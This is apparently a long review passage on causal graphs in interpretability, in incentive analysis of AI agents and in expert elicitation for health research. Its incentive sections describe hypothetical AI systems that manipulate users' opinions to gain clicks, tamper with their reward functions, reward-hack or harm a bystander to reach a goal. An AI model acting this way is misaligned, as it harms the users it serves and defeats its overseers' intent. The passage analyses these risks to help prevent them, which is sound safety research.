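Another possibility is that no single graph fits because the network uses different methods for different inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, studied a small language model, GPT-2 small, that they had trained to add three numbers, X, Y and Z. The model might add any two of them first. Suppose the base input is 2, 3, 4 and the source input is 6, 1, 5. Copying the intermediate sum has a different effect under each graph:

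| Intermediate sum | Value copied from the source | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y | 7 | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| Y + Z | 6 | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| X + Z | 11 | 11 + 3 = 14 |
| X + Y + Z | 12 | 12 |

The early layers stored the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 the model had finished adding them. In between, the graph that starts with X + Y fitted better than the graphs that start with the other two partial sums, but none of the three was fully accurate. The graph in the last row was perfectly accurate in every layer, but only because it doesn't specify how the model gets the answer, and copying everything relevant to the source's answer will produce that answer.

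Pîslar and colleagues therefore combine graphs, using different graphs for different inputs and leaving the rest unexplained. The higher the accuracy the researcher requires, the fewer inputs the combined graph explains. On both an arithmetic and a logic task, combined graphs explained more inputs than single graphs at every level of accuracy. The method shows which inputs an explanation doesn't cover, but the researcher must still propose the candidate graphs, and choosing among them for each input makes it easier to fit the data.

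For many tasks, nobody has a plausible graph to propose. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, June 2026) presents a method that learns the high-level graph from the network's activity. The paper gives the example of a network trained to predict how proteins fold, where people may not understand the network's method well enough to guess its graph. The approach adapts causal discovery and assumes that neurons influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors, which become the nodes of the high-level graph.

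Several different sets of factors could fit the same connections, so the researchers add an *anchor* assumption. Each factor must have at least one neuron that influences only that factor, and at least one that only that factor influences. They prove that, under this assumption and the standard ones of causal discovery, the graph's structure is unique apart from the order of the factors. The values of the factors remain ambiguous without further assumptions about the equations.

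On simulated systems with a known graph, the average correlation between the learned and true factors was 0.83 when the theory implied that a perfect 1 was possible. It fell to 0.63 when all the equations were non-linear, a case where the theory no longer guarantees a match on this measure. The researcher does not have to draw the graph with this method, but still has to make assumptions about its shape. Someone also has to work out what each factor means, which again involves proposing an interpretation and testing it.

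### Do researchers state their assumptions?

To judge a result from any of these methods, a reader needs to know the method's assumptions. *Position* (Lin and Liu, May 2026) examines whether interpretability papers state the conditions under which their evidence supports a causal claim. For causal abstraction, it lists two such conditions: the match between network and graph must hold under interventions, and the search must find a real alignment rather than a statistical artefact.

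None of the ten papers in their first audit had a section on these assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four did not state them. Five papers used a score such as accuracy to support a causal claim without separately explaining why the score would justify it, and three others did so in part. The two that kept the score and the causal claim separate were both mainly about how interpretability methods fail.

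A follow-up with two coders and 30 papers again found no sections dedicated to assumptions. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders, 19 or 26 of the papers gave a score instead of a statement of assumptions. But the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. An abstract seldom shows whether the main text has a section on assumptions, so finding none adds little to the first audit. The coders also agreed only 57 per cent of the time on how much a paper disclosed. The first audit did search the main texts, but it had one coder, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so it can't show how common the problem is across the field.

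Their remedy doesn't depend on the exact figures. They want authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions in a numbered section, test or stress the main ones, and explain what would change if those assumptions failed. For instance, a paper using distributed alignment search could report how the method's accuracy changes when the map is more flexible or the network's weights are random.

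*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that refuses harmful requests to show why the wording of a claim matters. If a pattern of activity in a layer predicts refusals, the researcher can say that the layer contains information about refusal. If forcing the pattern makes the model refuse more often, the researcher can say that this intervention changes refusals on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that the pattern is *the* refusal mechanism or that it will work against a new way of tricking the model, which a developer who relies on it as a safeguard needs to know.

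### Explanations that need a graph of the world

Even if a lender could use interpretability to learn exactly how its model reached every decision, a rejected applicant might still ask what to do to get the loan. *Recourse* methods try to answer this question. According to *Position* (Karimi, 2026), a correct answer requires the true causal model of the world as well as knowledge of the lender's model, because changing one thing in a person's life can change others.

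Karimi proves that the true structural causal model is enough to answer six basic kinds of question about data, models and decisions, assuming it has no loops or unmeasured confounders. The proof is of limited help because Karimi defines a correct answer as one that agrees with that model. It doesn't help a lender obtain the model, and a recourse method has to work with whatever graph the lender has.

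Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income to twice their savings, both in thousands of pounds, and approves the loan if the total is at least 100. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 20 scores 80. The lender could advise them to earn more, but how much more they need depends on whether extra income also raises their savings. If it does, suppose each extra pound adds 50 pence to savings.

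| Advice | Score if income raises savings | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise income by 10 | 50 + 2 × 25 = 100 | 50 + 2 × 20 = 90 |
| Raise income by 20 | 60 + 2 × 30 = 120 | 60 + 2 × 20 = 100 |

If a lender wrongly leaves out the arrow from income to savings, it will tell the applicant to raise their income by twice as much as necessary. If it wrongly includes the arrow, it will tell them to raise their income by 10 and then reject them again. The lender also needs to know how much income affects savings. If each extra pound of income adds only 30 pence to savings, an applicant who follows the advice to earn 10 more will score 96, which is still too low.

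## How incentive analysis depends on the analyst's diagram

An AI agent trained to maximise a reward may influence other things as a means to that reward, including some its developers may not want it to influence, such as its users' opinions. Analysts use *incentive analysis* to identify in advance which variables an agent could gain by influencing. They draw a causal graph of the agent and its surroundings, then look for certain paths in it.

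This kind of graph is a *causal influence diagram*. It has nodes for the agent's decisions, for its utilities, whose total the agent tries to maximise, and for everything else. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent can see that variable when it decides. Other arrows mean direct influence, as usual. A decision has no equation until the agent adopts a *policy*, a rule that turns what it sees into an action. People traditionally used influence diagrams to make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict how trained systems will behave.

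### The path test

Suppose an agent chooses D, which is 0 or 1. A variable W copies D, and the agent's utility is U = W + D. The best choice is D = 1, which gives a utility of 2. If the agent still chose 1 but W took the value it would have had under D = 0, the utility would be only 1. The agent therefore has an *instrumental control incentive* over W. In general, it has one over a variable X if, under every optimal policy,

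E[U with X as it would be under action d] ≠ E[U]

for some action d, given what the agent can see.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility:

decision → … → X → … → utility

If there is no such path, no equations that fit the diagram can create the incentive. If there is a path, some equations would create it, but the real ones may not. The test can therefore rule out an incentive but can't establish one. Ruling one out relies on missing arrows, which are the strong claims in a causal graph.

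Carey (2024) shows in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that watching the agent may not reveal a missing arrow. For example, replacing U = W + D with U = 2D removes W's influence on the utility.

| | W | U = W + D | U = 2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent chooses 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent chooses 1, W forced to 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The two models give the same results under every policy, but only the first has an incentive over W. To tell them apart, the analyst has to intervene on W.

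A related test finds *response incentives*, which exist for a variable if every optimal policy responds to it. In Everitt and colleagues' example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their diagram, race influences which school a student attends and school influences grades, but gender influences neither. The analyst deletes the arrow from gender to the prediction, because gender can't make the prediction more accurate, and then checks which variables still have a path to the prediction. Race does, through school, so the most accurate predictor may have to be counterfactually unfair with respect to race. Under this diagram there is no response incentive for gender, but if biased marking means that gender does affect grades, the analyst should have kept the arrow from gender to the prediction.

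*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. *MONA* (2025) uses the path test to analyse a training method meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has one only over the immediate state and the reward and approval that come with it. The proof would fail if overseers waited to see later outcomes before giving approval, because that would add an arrow from those outcomes to the approval. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes the analysis as identifying an agent's incentives "given a causal graph".

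### A recommender that changes its users

Everitt and colleagues' main safety example is a system that chooses posts to show a user and earns a reward for each click. The diagram contains this chain:

original opinions → model of opinions → posts → influenced opinions → clicks

The original opinions also affect the influenced ones, and the posts affect clicks directly. The influenced opinions lie on a path from the decision (posts) to the utility (clicks), so the system may have an incentive to change them. For example, it may show posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users' clicks are easier to predict.

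The proposed redesign rewards the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions:

posts → predicted clicks ← model of opinions

The posts still influence the user's opinions, but those opinions no longer influence the reward. The path has gone, and so has the incentive.

A comment on *Counterfactual control incentives*, a post discussed below, gives an example of the benefit. The system picks five posts, each ending with a link to the next. A user follows a link to a cat post with probability 0.5 and to a panda post with probability 0.4. But anyone who reads one panda post becomes so fond of pandas that they click on all the rest.

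| All five posts about | Expected clicks | Clicks predicted from original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A system that earns rewards for real clicks will show pandas and change its users' tastes. The redesigned system will show cats.

### The path the analyst left out

Everitt and colleagues warn that the predictions must reflect what the original user would click on, without including the effect of earlier posts. Suppose the developer overlooks this and retrains the click predictor after a week on that week's clicks. If the system has been showing pandas, then out of every 100 users, 40 click on the first link and go on to click on all four others. The total is 200 clicks on 260 links, so a predictor that learns the average click rate for each topic will give every panda link a 77 per cent chance of being clicked. If training rewards the system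 for its total predicted clicks over two weeks, it scores higher by showing pandas.

| Posts in both weeks | Reward in week 1 | Reward in week 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.94 |
| Pandas | 0.66 | 2.44 | 3.10 |

The true diagram contains a path that the analyst left out:

posts → influenced opinions → click records → predicted clicks

Although the theorem is correct for both diagrams, the path test would flag influenced opinions only on the true one. The test still finds no incentive on the analyst's diagram, so the analyst certifies a system that gains by changing its users' tastes.

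This kind of omission is realistic. According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), many recommendation algorithms assume that users' preferences never change, even though recommendations change them. Everitt and colleagues accept that the analyst must know the causal relationships, but add that these often follow from the designers' own choices.

In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) describe a system whose incentives depend on a single arrow in the diagram. The system predicts share prices, and it has no incentive to influence them if its predictions can't affect the market. But if traders act on its predictions, it could bankrupt a company by predicting that the company's shares will become worthless, and receive a perfect score for accuracy. Whether the diagram needs an arrow from prediction to price depends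 on how people use the system, which its designers may not control.

By the same paper's standard, an accurate diagram has a directed path from one variable to another exactly when changing the first from outside could affect the second. The analyst can still merge variables, split them or leave some out. For example, an analyst can draw a diagram for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, without a node for the reward function. The path test then can't detect an incentive to tamper with that function. If the analyst adds a node for the function, which the agent's actions can influence, the path appears.

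### Training as if a path did not exist

Sometimes the analyst knows about a harmful path but can't remove it from the world. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training the agent as if the path did not exist. Their method is for variables they call *delicate*, such as political beliefs, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. If Z is the delicate variable, the agent's reward for an action a is

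U(a, Z as it would be under a default action)

The agent gets credit only for effects of its action that don't come from changing Z. Rewarding clicks predicted from a user's original opinions is a special case that holds Z at its starting value.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because it now calculates from the person's new position. A penalty for pushing would also work in this simple case, but the method is meant for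 cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty.

Suppose the analyst's model has a separate variable for whether the path is clear, with an arrow to it from barging but none from the person's position. When the training calculation puts the person back on the path, the path still counts as clear, so the short way earns 10 again and the agent barges.

The method also needs an estimate of how the delicate variable would have changed by default. The developer can simulate a trusted policy, use a rule for how the variable normally changes, or assume it stays the same. In most multi-step tasks, experiments alone can't identify the path-specific effect, so the developer needs a simulation or further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues also note that it is hard to choose variables and draw the graph in real settings, that mental states are hard to observe, and that what counts as delicate is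 an ethical decision.

Even with the right graph, the agent may change the delicate variable as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, treating users' preferences as delicate. Preferences drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive makes the system safe only if unintended influence is harmless, a condition the researchers call *stability* and consider hard to prove.

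### Swords, maces and hidden variables

In *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), Armstrong and Gorman object that the redesign can fail even when the harmful path is missing from the diagram. Their example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players to get them to spend more money. A new player who loses to someone with an expensive weapon may decide the weapon was the reason for the loss and buy it. To prevent this, the designer rewards the system for the purchases players would have made with their original ranking of the weapons.

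This works if the choice is between a plain sword and a flashy, expensive one that is no better. Both opponents teach the player the same skills, and only the ranking differs. But suppose the expensive weapon is a mace. Losing to a mace raises the player's opinion of maces and also teaches them how to use one. The reward depends on what a player with the original ranking and the new knowledge would buy, and the system never meets such a player. At least two prediction rules fit everything it has seen:

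| Player's state | Observed? | Prediction if purchases follow ranking | Prediction if purchases follow knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranking, knows swords | Yes | Sword | Sword |
| Prefers maces, knows maces | Yes | Mace | Mace |
| Original ranking, knows maces | Never | Sword | Mace |

If the system learns the rule based on knowledge, it keeps pushing the mace even after the original ranking is restored. This risk was not visible in the simpler diagram, because the player's knowledge was hidden inside the arrow from opponent to purchases. Real data might include a few players in the missing row, but they could be unusual. One might be an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks, and the system would base its treatment of everyone on that player.

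In a comment on the post, the researchers behind the diagrams agreed that an agent can influence a variable without having a control incentive over it. They had already added "instrumental" to the term to make this clearer. Armstrong replied that the problem was worse than a side effect, since the agent could learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the player.

Another commenter objected to how Armstrong and Gorman drew the game. They left out other ways the opponent can affect purchases, such as by stealing possessions that the player then has to replace. They also drew no arrow between knowledge and ranking, although the two change together. Once knowledge has its own node, the designer can hold it at its original value as well. This fixes the example, but the same fix works only for variables that someone thinks to draw. The commenter adds that each fix makes the system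 worse at selling, and that it would be simpler to choose opponents at random.

The objection does not refute the theorem. If the system were rewarded for what players would actually have bought with their original ranking, it would gain nothing by changing that ranking. But the developer has to estimate those purchases from data that doesn't include them, and removing an arrow from the diagram doesn't make that possible.

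### Finding the agents by experiment

The analyst also has to decide which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) says that modellers often assume a causal model "without much justification", and that their errors can lead to mistakes in the safety analysis. The paper proposes checking the diagram by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a firm is an agent because it would change its prices if its customers became more sensitive to price, but a rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not, because it would do nothing if the pipe became wider.

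Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left |
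|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The best choice changes from right to left if the cheese is moved, or if the ice is made so slippery that the mouse usually goes the opposite way from the one it chose. Whether the mouse is an agent depends on whether it switches to left when it has a chance to learn about the change, however often it got the cheese before.

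By the same definition, most trained AI policies are not agents once training ends, because they no longer adapt. The policy and its training process together are an agent, because training would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Give each variable a *mechanism* node, which represents the rule that determines it. For the mouse, these are p, q and the mouse's own rule for choosing a direction.
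2. Find the arrows. Hold everything fixed except two nodes, change one of them and see whether the other responds. The mouse's rule responds to both p and q.
3. Separate means from ends. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means. The cheese isn't a means to anything else in the diagram.
4. Label the nodes. A variable is a decision if its rule adapts for the sake of something further along, and a utility if a decision adapts for its sake.

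Another algorithm works in reverse. It starts from a diagram with labelled decisions and utilities and draws the arrows that should exist between the mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues prove that the experimental procedure finds the correct diagram under five assumptions. For example, agents must respond optimally to every change, and the experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its parents in any way. The procedure can fail when an assumption does not hold. For instance, it labels a human and a robot with the same goal as a single agent.

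The procedure also takes the list of variables as given. If the experimenter leaves out the cheese, it will label the mouse's position as the mouse's goal. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether something counts as a decision or a utility depends on which other variables are in the model. The experimenter must know how to measure and set every variable and mechanism, and how to let the agent find out about the changes. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to agents that know about only some of the changes when they choose their policies.

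The procedure can correct a mistake in the analysis of *actor-critic* systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the one the critic rates highest. An analyst might reasonably treat the critic as the only agent, with accurate predictions as its goal. In that diagram, neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's decision to its goal, so the path test finds no incentive to influence either, even though the system as a whole acts to influence both. The procedure identifies the actor and critic as two agents with different goals, so the path test, which assumes a single agent, doesn't apply. In a coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent, the test does find the incentives.

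### Two readings of one diagram

Kenton and colleagues also revisited the recommender that is rewarded for predicted clicks. Everitt worked on both papers, and the second casts doubt on the first's safety claim. Suppose the developer trained the click predictor on past users, as is common, and never retrains it. Changes in the current user's opinions can't affect the predictions, so the original diagram is correct and has no harmful path. But the past users' clicks partly reflect how people's opinions change when they see certain posts. If people reacted differently, the developer would have trained a different predictor, and the recommender would have learned a different policy.

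In terms of mechanisms, the path is

how opinions respond to posts → how the reward is calculated → the recommender's policy

The recommender therefore adapts to the way it influences people, which Kenton and colleagues take as a sign of goal-directed influence. If the developer instead builds the predictor in a way that doesn't depend on how opinions respond to posts, this path disappears. The original diagram is the same in both cases, so the path test can't distinguish them.

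Kenton and colleagues conclude that analysts can trust the path test only when nothing influences any mechanism other than the agents' own decision rules. They consider this a reasonable assumption in many settings, but an analyst can't check it from the ordinary diagram alone. In the click predictor example, the analyst would have to ask where the predictor's training data came from.

### What a correct diagram leaves open

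Carey, who helped develop these methods, considers them useful for organising research but says practical applications are much rarer. The methods show that reward tampering, manipulation of users and several other problems share a structure, and that path-specific objectives cover many of the proposed solutions. But to stop a recommender from manipulating its users, the developer needs either the system's own causal model of the manipulation or data on how users' preferences would change naturally. Most advanced AI systems don't use explicit causal models, and the data may be expensive.

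Richens and Everitt prove that a sufficiently robust agent must have learned a causal model, which developers might be able to use. Carey replies that real systems aren't that robust, and that what they know may be spread across millions of weights, where developers can't easily read or change it.

The path test also can't measure how strong an incentive is. A recommender that gains one extra click in a million by changing opinions gets the same result as one that doubles its clicks. To measure the difference, the analyst would need to know how often users would click on the posts they saw if they held the opinions that other posts would have given them. Even experiments generally can't establish this without further assumptions, as with other counterfactuals about individuals. Carey suggests making those assumptions explicit or finding definitions of incentives that are easier to test.

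## Getting the graph from experts

The designer of a recommender system may know which arrows belong in its causal graph, but a lender or a hospital usually has to ask other people what influences what. *Elicitation* means obtaining a causal graph from people by a set procedure. Health researchers have documented it best, since they often have to estimate a treatment's effect without a randomised trial.

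Even health researchers have little guidance on getting causal graphs from experts. Poppe, Steen and colleagues (2024), in *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, found 11 guides to building causal graphs, none of which described how to involve experts. Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection on modern methods*, give a rare detailed account of a workshop. They asked 20 people, including patients, doctors, managers and researchers, about online consultations, in which patients in England write to their doctor's practice instead of phoning or visiting. One group considered how these consultations affect the use of hospital services.

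### The procedure

Together, the guides and the workshop suggest seven steps. Poppe and colleagues use the example of whether exercise improves working memory in people aged 65 to 80.

1. Fix the question. Here it is whether at least 150 minutes of exercise in one week affects performance on a memory test the next day. Whether memory affects exercise is a separate question and needs its own graph.
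2. Choose the variables. Start with common causes of exercise and memory, such as age and smoking, then add common causes of any two variables already in the graph. Each variable should be specific and measurable ("years of schooling", not "education"), and the exposure should be something that someone could in principle set. Experts should still name important causes that the dataset lacks.
3. Put the variables in order of time. Sleep quality before the week of exercise may be a common cause of exercise and memory. Sleep quality on the night after it can be a mediator but not a common cause.
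4. For each pair, ask whether the earlier variable could directly affect the later one.
5. Write down a reason for every arrow left out.
6. Merge the graphs that different people or groups have drawn.
7. Record any disagreements that remain.

The experts should also explain how cases got into the data. People who exercise a lot and people who worry about their memory may both be keen to join a study of exercise and memory. Joining is then a collider, and a study of volunteers holds it fixed. Plečko and colleagues suspected this kind of selection in their intensive-care data. Only three of the 11 guides describe adding a node for it.

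Choosing the variables can be harder than drawing the arrows. According to *DoWhy* (2021), a paper on a software library for causal analysis, experts often struggle to decide which factors belong in the graph and how finely to divide them. Some confuse correlation with causation or don't understand the system well enough to answer. An expert who can't draw an arrow may still be able to state a constraint, for example that nothing in the graph can influence a patient's age.

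### Sixty-six questions

A graph with n variables has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the experts' work grows quickly as variables are added. Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, reviewed published graphs in health research and found a median of 12 variables, which make 66 pairs. In *Consensus elements for observational research on COVID-19-related long-term outcomes* (Admon, Wander and colleagues, 2022), 31 investigators named 49 possible risk factors.

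| Graph | Variables | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Median published graph | 12 | 66 |
| Online consultations, final graph | at least 17 | at least 136 |
| Largest graph in Tennant and colleagues' review | 28 | 378 |
| Every Covid risk factor, plus infection and death | 51 | 1,275 |

Rodrigues and colleagues had planned to start with every possible arrow and ask the experts which ones to remove. They allowed 30 minutes, or about 13 seconds per pair of variables for a graph as large as their final one. The experts spent the time naming confounders instead. The researchers filled in the missing arrows afterwards and emailed the graphs to the participants to check.

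Admon and colleagues divided 50 people into four groups, each with its own outcome. After two days, no group had finished a graph. A core group of four then needed four more meetings to draft one for the effect of infection on death within 12 months. To keep it readable, they combined related factors, such as heart disease and kidney disease, into broader ones, such as "comorbidities". Replacing the 49 factors with ten broader ones would reduce the number of pairs of variables from 1,275 to 66. But a combined factor doesn't show any arrows between its members, and an expert who leaves out an arrow from "comorbidities" is ruling out an influence from any of them.

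Six of the 11 guides start from a sparse graph and add arrows where theory or logic suggests an influence. Two start with every arrow and remove the implausible ones. The difference matters most for pairs of variables that nobody discusses properly, which get no arrow in the first approach and one in the second. Removing arrows is safer because a missing arrow is the stronger claim. Tennant and colleagues recommend assuming an arrow unless there is a reason to omit it.

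However, a graph with every possible arrow rules nothing out. If it includes a hidden variable that comes before the exposure, that variable is automatically a confounder, and the data can't identify the effect without further assumptions. Dense graphs are also hard to read. Tennant and colleagues made mistakes counting the nodes and arrows in 56 of 144 published graphs, and mistakes were more common in larger graphs.

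### Lists, words and drawings

Asking an expert to draw the graph is quick, but the drawing may not show what the expert believes. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) describes an experiment in which people spent 100 rounds learning how three variables behaved. They then drew a graph and answered questions about what would happen under each intervention. Their answers predicted their later choices well, but their drawings predicted neither the choices nor the answers.

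These participants were not experts working on a familiar subject, but experts could have the same difficulty. Ambuehl and colleagues point out that people who draw a graph may not realise that leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than including one. A list of possible relationships makes them consider each one, but it soon becomes too long and may suggest influences they would never have thought of.

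Letting people explain in their own words is more natural, but someone then has to turn the explanation into a graph. In a study of what people thought had caused inflation to rise, two research assistants separately drew a graph for each answer. When one drew an arrow, the other drew the same arrow 77 per cent of the time, but their graphs matched exactly for only 51 per cent of answers. When one assistant's graph included an indirect effect, the two graphs matched exactly 21 per cent of the time. Some apparent disagreement between experts may therefore come from the people who turn their answers into graphs.

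### Building a graph from published studies

A modeller can also use experts' published work. The ESC-DAG protocol ("evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs") starts with a systematic review of studies on the question. For each study, the modeller draws a graph of the exposure, the outcome and every variable the study controlled for, with a line between every pair. The modeller then uses causal theory to decide whether to give each line a direction or remove it, and gives a reason for each decision. Finally, the modeller merges the graphs and combines similar variables.

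*Ethnoracial disparities in breast cancer treatment time and survival* also merges a set of graphs, one per study, and combines variables only if they plausibly belong to a broader concept, have the same parents and children, and have similar effects. These rules prevent some of the errors that come from grouping variables by name alone.

Poppe and colleagues point out that the original researchers may have chosen their control variables without any causal reasoning, and that the protocol would carry those choices into the new graph. The protocol also takes a lot of work when there are many studies and is of little use when there are few, as there may be for a newly deployed AI system.

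Rodrigues and colleagues also drew their own graphs from the literature, so they could compare them with the experts' graphs. For hospital use, the final graph had 15 confounders. Seven appeared in both the experts' graph and the researchers', including age, income and health. Six came only from the researchers, such as the doctor's experience and the number of patients per provider. Two came only from the experts: command of English and digital literacy. Both could easily affect whether a patient uses a written online service.

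### Merging the graphs

Experts who work as a group can correct one another's misunderstandings, but they may defer to whoever is most senior or confident. If they work alone, more of their differences show, and the modeller has to reconcile them. *Building causal models in pain research* combines both approaches. Researchers and people with chronic pain met in separate workshops, where each person gave their views individually before the group tried to agree. The project then merged the two groups' graphs with a third from the literature.

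Experts have less work to do if a small team drafts a graph for them to correct, as in *Urinary tract infections in children*. But they may accept an omission they would have noticed if they had started from scratch.

In a *Delphi* study, experts answer questionnaires over several rounds until enough of them agree. *Developing DELPHI expert consensus rules for a digital twin model* turned a draft graph of stroke care into 20 statements, each with six parts, for experts to assess. *Co-developing a comprehensive disease policy model with stakeholders*, on malaria in pregnancy, had 12 experts and defined consensus as 70 per cent agreement, so nine votes were enough. A graph that includes only the consensus would not show that three experts had objected.

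Voting on one arrow at a time can also produce a graph that nobody believes. Suppose three experts draw these graphs:

- stress → poor sleep → illness
- poor sleep → illness → stress
- illness → stress → poor sleep

Two of the three experts voted for each of the arrows stress → poor sleep, poor sleep → illness and illness → stress. If the modeller keeps all three arrows, the merged graph contains a loop, although no expert drew one. Putting dates on the variables first, such as stress in January and sleep in February, avoids this.

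*Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) instead treats the experts' answers about pairs of variables as data and looks for the single graph that fits them best. This could rule out loops, but the result depends on how well the questions drew out what the experts know.

Rodrigues and colleagues kept every confounder that either side had named, which is cautious as long as they really are confounders. One of the researchers' additions was the waiting time for an ordinary appointment. A long wait may push patients to consult online, but online consultations may also shorten the wait. If the analyst uses waiting times recorded after the service began, the variable could be a mediator, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect.

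### What researchers report

Tennant and colleagues reviewed 234 health research articles from 1999 to 2017 that reported using causal graphs. Only 62 per cent made a graph available, and only 21 per cent stated exactly which effect the researchers wanted to estimate. The median graph had 29 arrows. With 12 variables, a graph that size leaves 37 of its 66 pairs unconnected, and each missing arrow needs a reason. Only eight of the 144 available graphs came with citations for any of the arrows the researchers had included. No article reported checking its graph against the data.

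A more recent audit covers four leading medical journals. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 graphs and found that:

- 70 per cent came with no stated support for their arrows. Another 15 per cent came with a claim of supporting evidence but no citation.
- 15 per cent came with a report that experts had been involved.
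- 36 per cent came with a statement that the researchers had drawn them when designing the study.
- 54 per cent implied a different set of control variables from the one the researchers used.

The last figure covers two kinds of mismatch. In 19 cases, the researchers failed to adjust for every confounder in their graph, usually because they lacked the data. In 23 cases, they adjusted for variables the graph didn't require, and seven of those cases involved variables that weren't in the graph. So a reader who checked only the graph would often be checking assumptions the analysis didn't follow.

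Researchers may have consulted experts without saying so, or been experts themselves, so the audit is a better measure of reporting than of practice. Deng and Du also didn't examine whether the mismatches changed the results. But they left out studies whose graphs were unavailable, so the audit probably understates the problem.

Watson, Hickman and colleagues (2023), in *Directed acyclic graphs in perioperative observational research*, checked 19 studies of surgical patients against the ESC-DAG protocol. None showed evidence of a structured search for variables in earlier studies, and only three both included unmeasured variables in the graph and discussed their implications. None of the 19 cited the protocol, and four predated it, so the researchers may not have known about it.

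AI safety seems to have no comparable audit of its causal graphs. Lin and Liu's work on interpretability papers comes closest, but it examines whether researchers state their assumptions, not how they obtained their graphs. Without such an audit, we can't tell how often people who draw graphs for fairness or incentive analysis consult experts or justify the arrows they leave out.

### When experts draw different graphs

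Few studies have measured how much difference the choice of expert makes. In *From open science to credible science*, Dee, Kimmel and colleagues asked two ecologists on their team to draw graphs for the same question: how much does drought reduce plant growth in a New Mexico grassland, and how much of that reduction comes from drier soil? The data came from an experiment that used shelters to keep out 66 per cent of growing-season rain.

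The first ecologist's graph implied adjusting for the vegetation and soil before the experiment, and the second's for yearly rainfall, average temperature and the original vegetation cover.

| Change in plant growth (95% interval) | First graph | Second graph |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect of drought | −87.6 (−101.8 to −73.6) | −88.4 (−98.0 to −78.9) |
| Part that runs through soil moisture | −1.7 (−11.3 to 8.4) | 0.8 (−4.2 to 5.8) |

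The graphs differed considerably but gave nearly the same estimates. This isn't surprising for the total effect, because the experimenters had assigned the shelters at random, which removes the arrows into drought whatever the experts think. The estimate for soil moisture is a better test, since the experimenters had not randomised soil moisture. Under both graphs, soil moisture appears to have carried little of the effect. But both graphs included soil properties that the researchers had not measured, so the two estimates could share the same bias.

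Debertin, Jurado Vélez and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Subject-matter Expertise for Variable Selection in Causal Effect Estimation*, compared several ways of building a graph on a question whose answer they thought they knew. They estimated how taking the pills regularly affected the risk of death among placebo patients in a trial of heart drugs. The right answer is presumably zero, since a placebo shouldn't prevent death.

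When Debertin and colleagues adjusted only for patients' characteristics at the start of the trial, the choice of graph made little difference and the estimates stayed biased. Agreement between estimates from different graphs is therefore weak evidence that any of the graphs is right. The choice mattered more when they adjusted for characteristics that changed during the trial. The best results came from graphs whose makers had first listed everything that might predict death. Adjusting for variables that predicted only whether patients took their pills made it harder to remove the bias. Experts should perhaps list the causes of the outcome before thinking about who receives the treatment.

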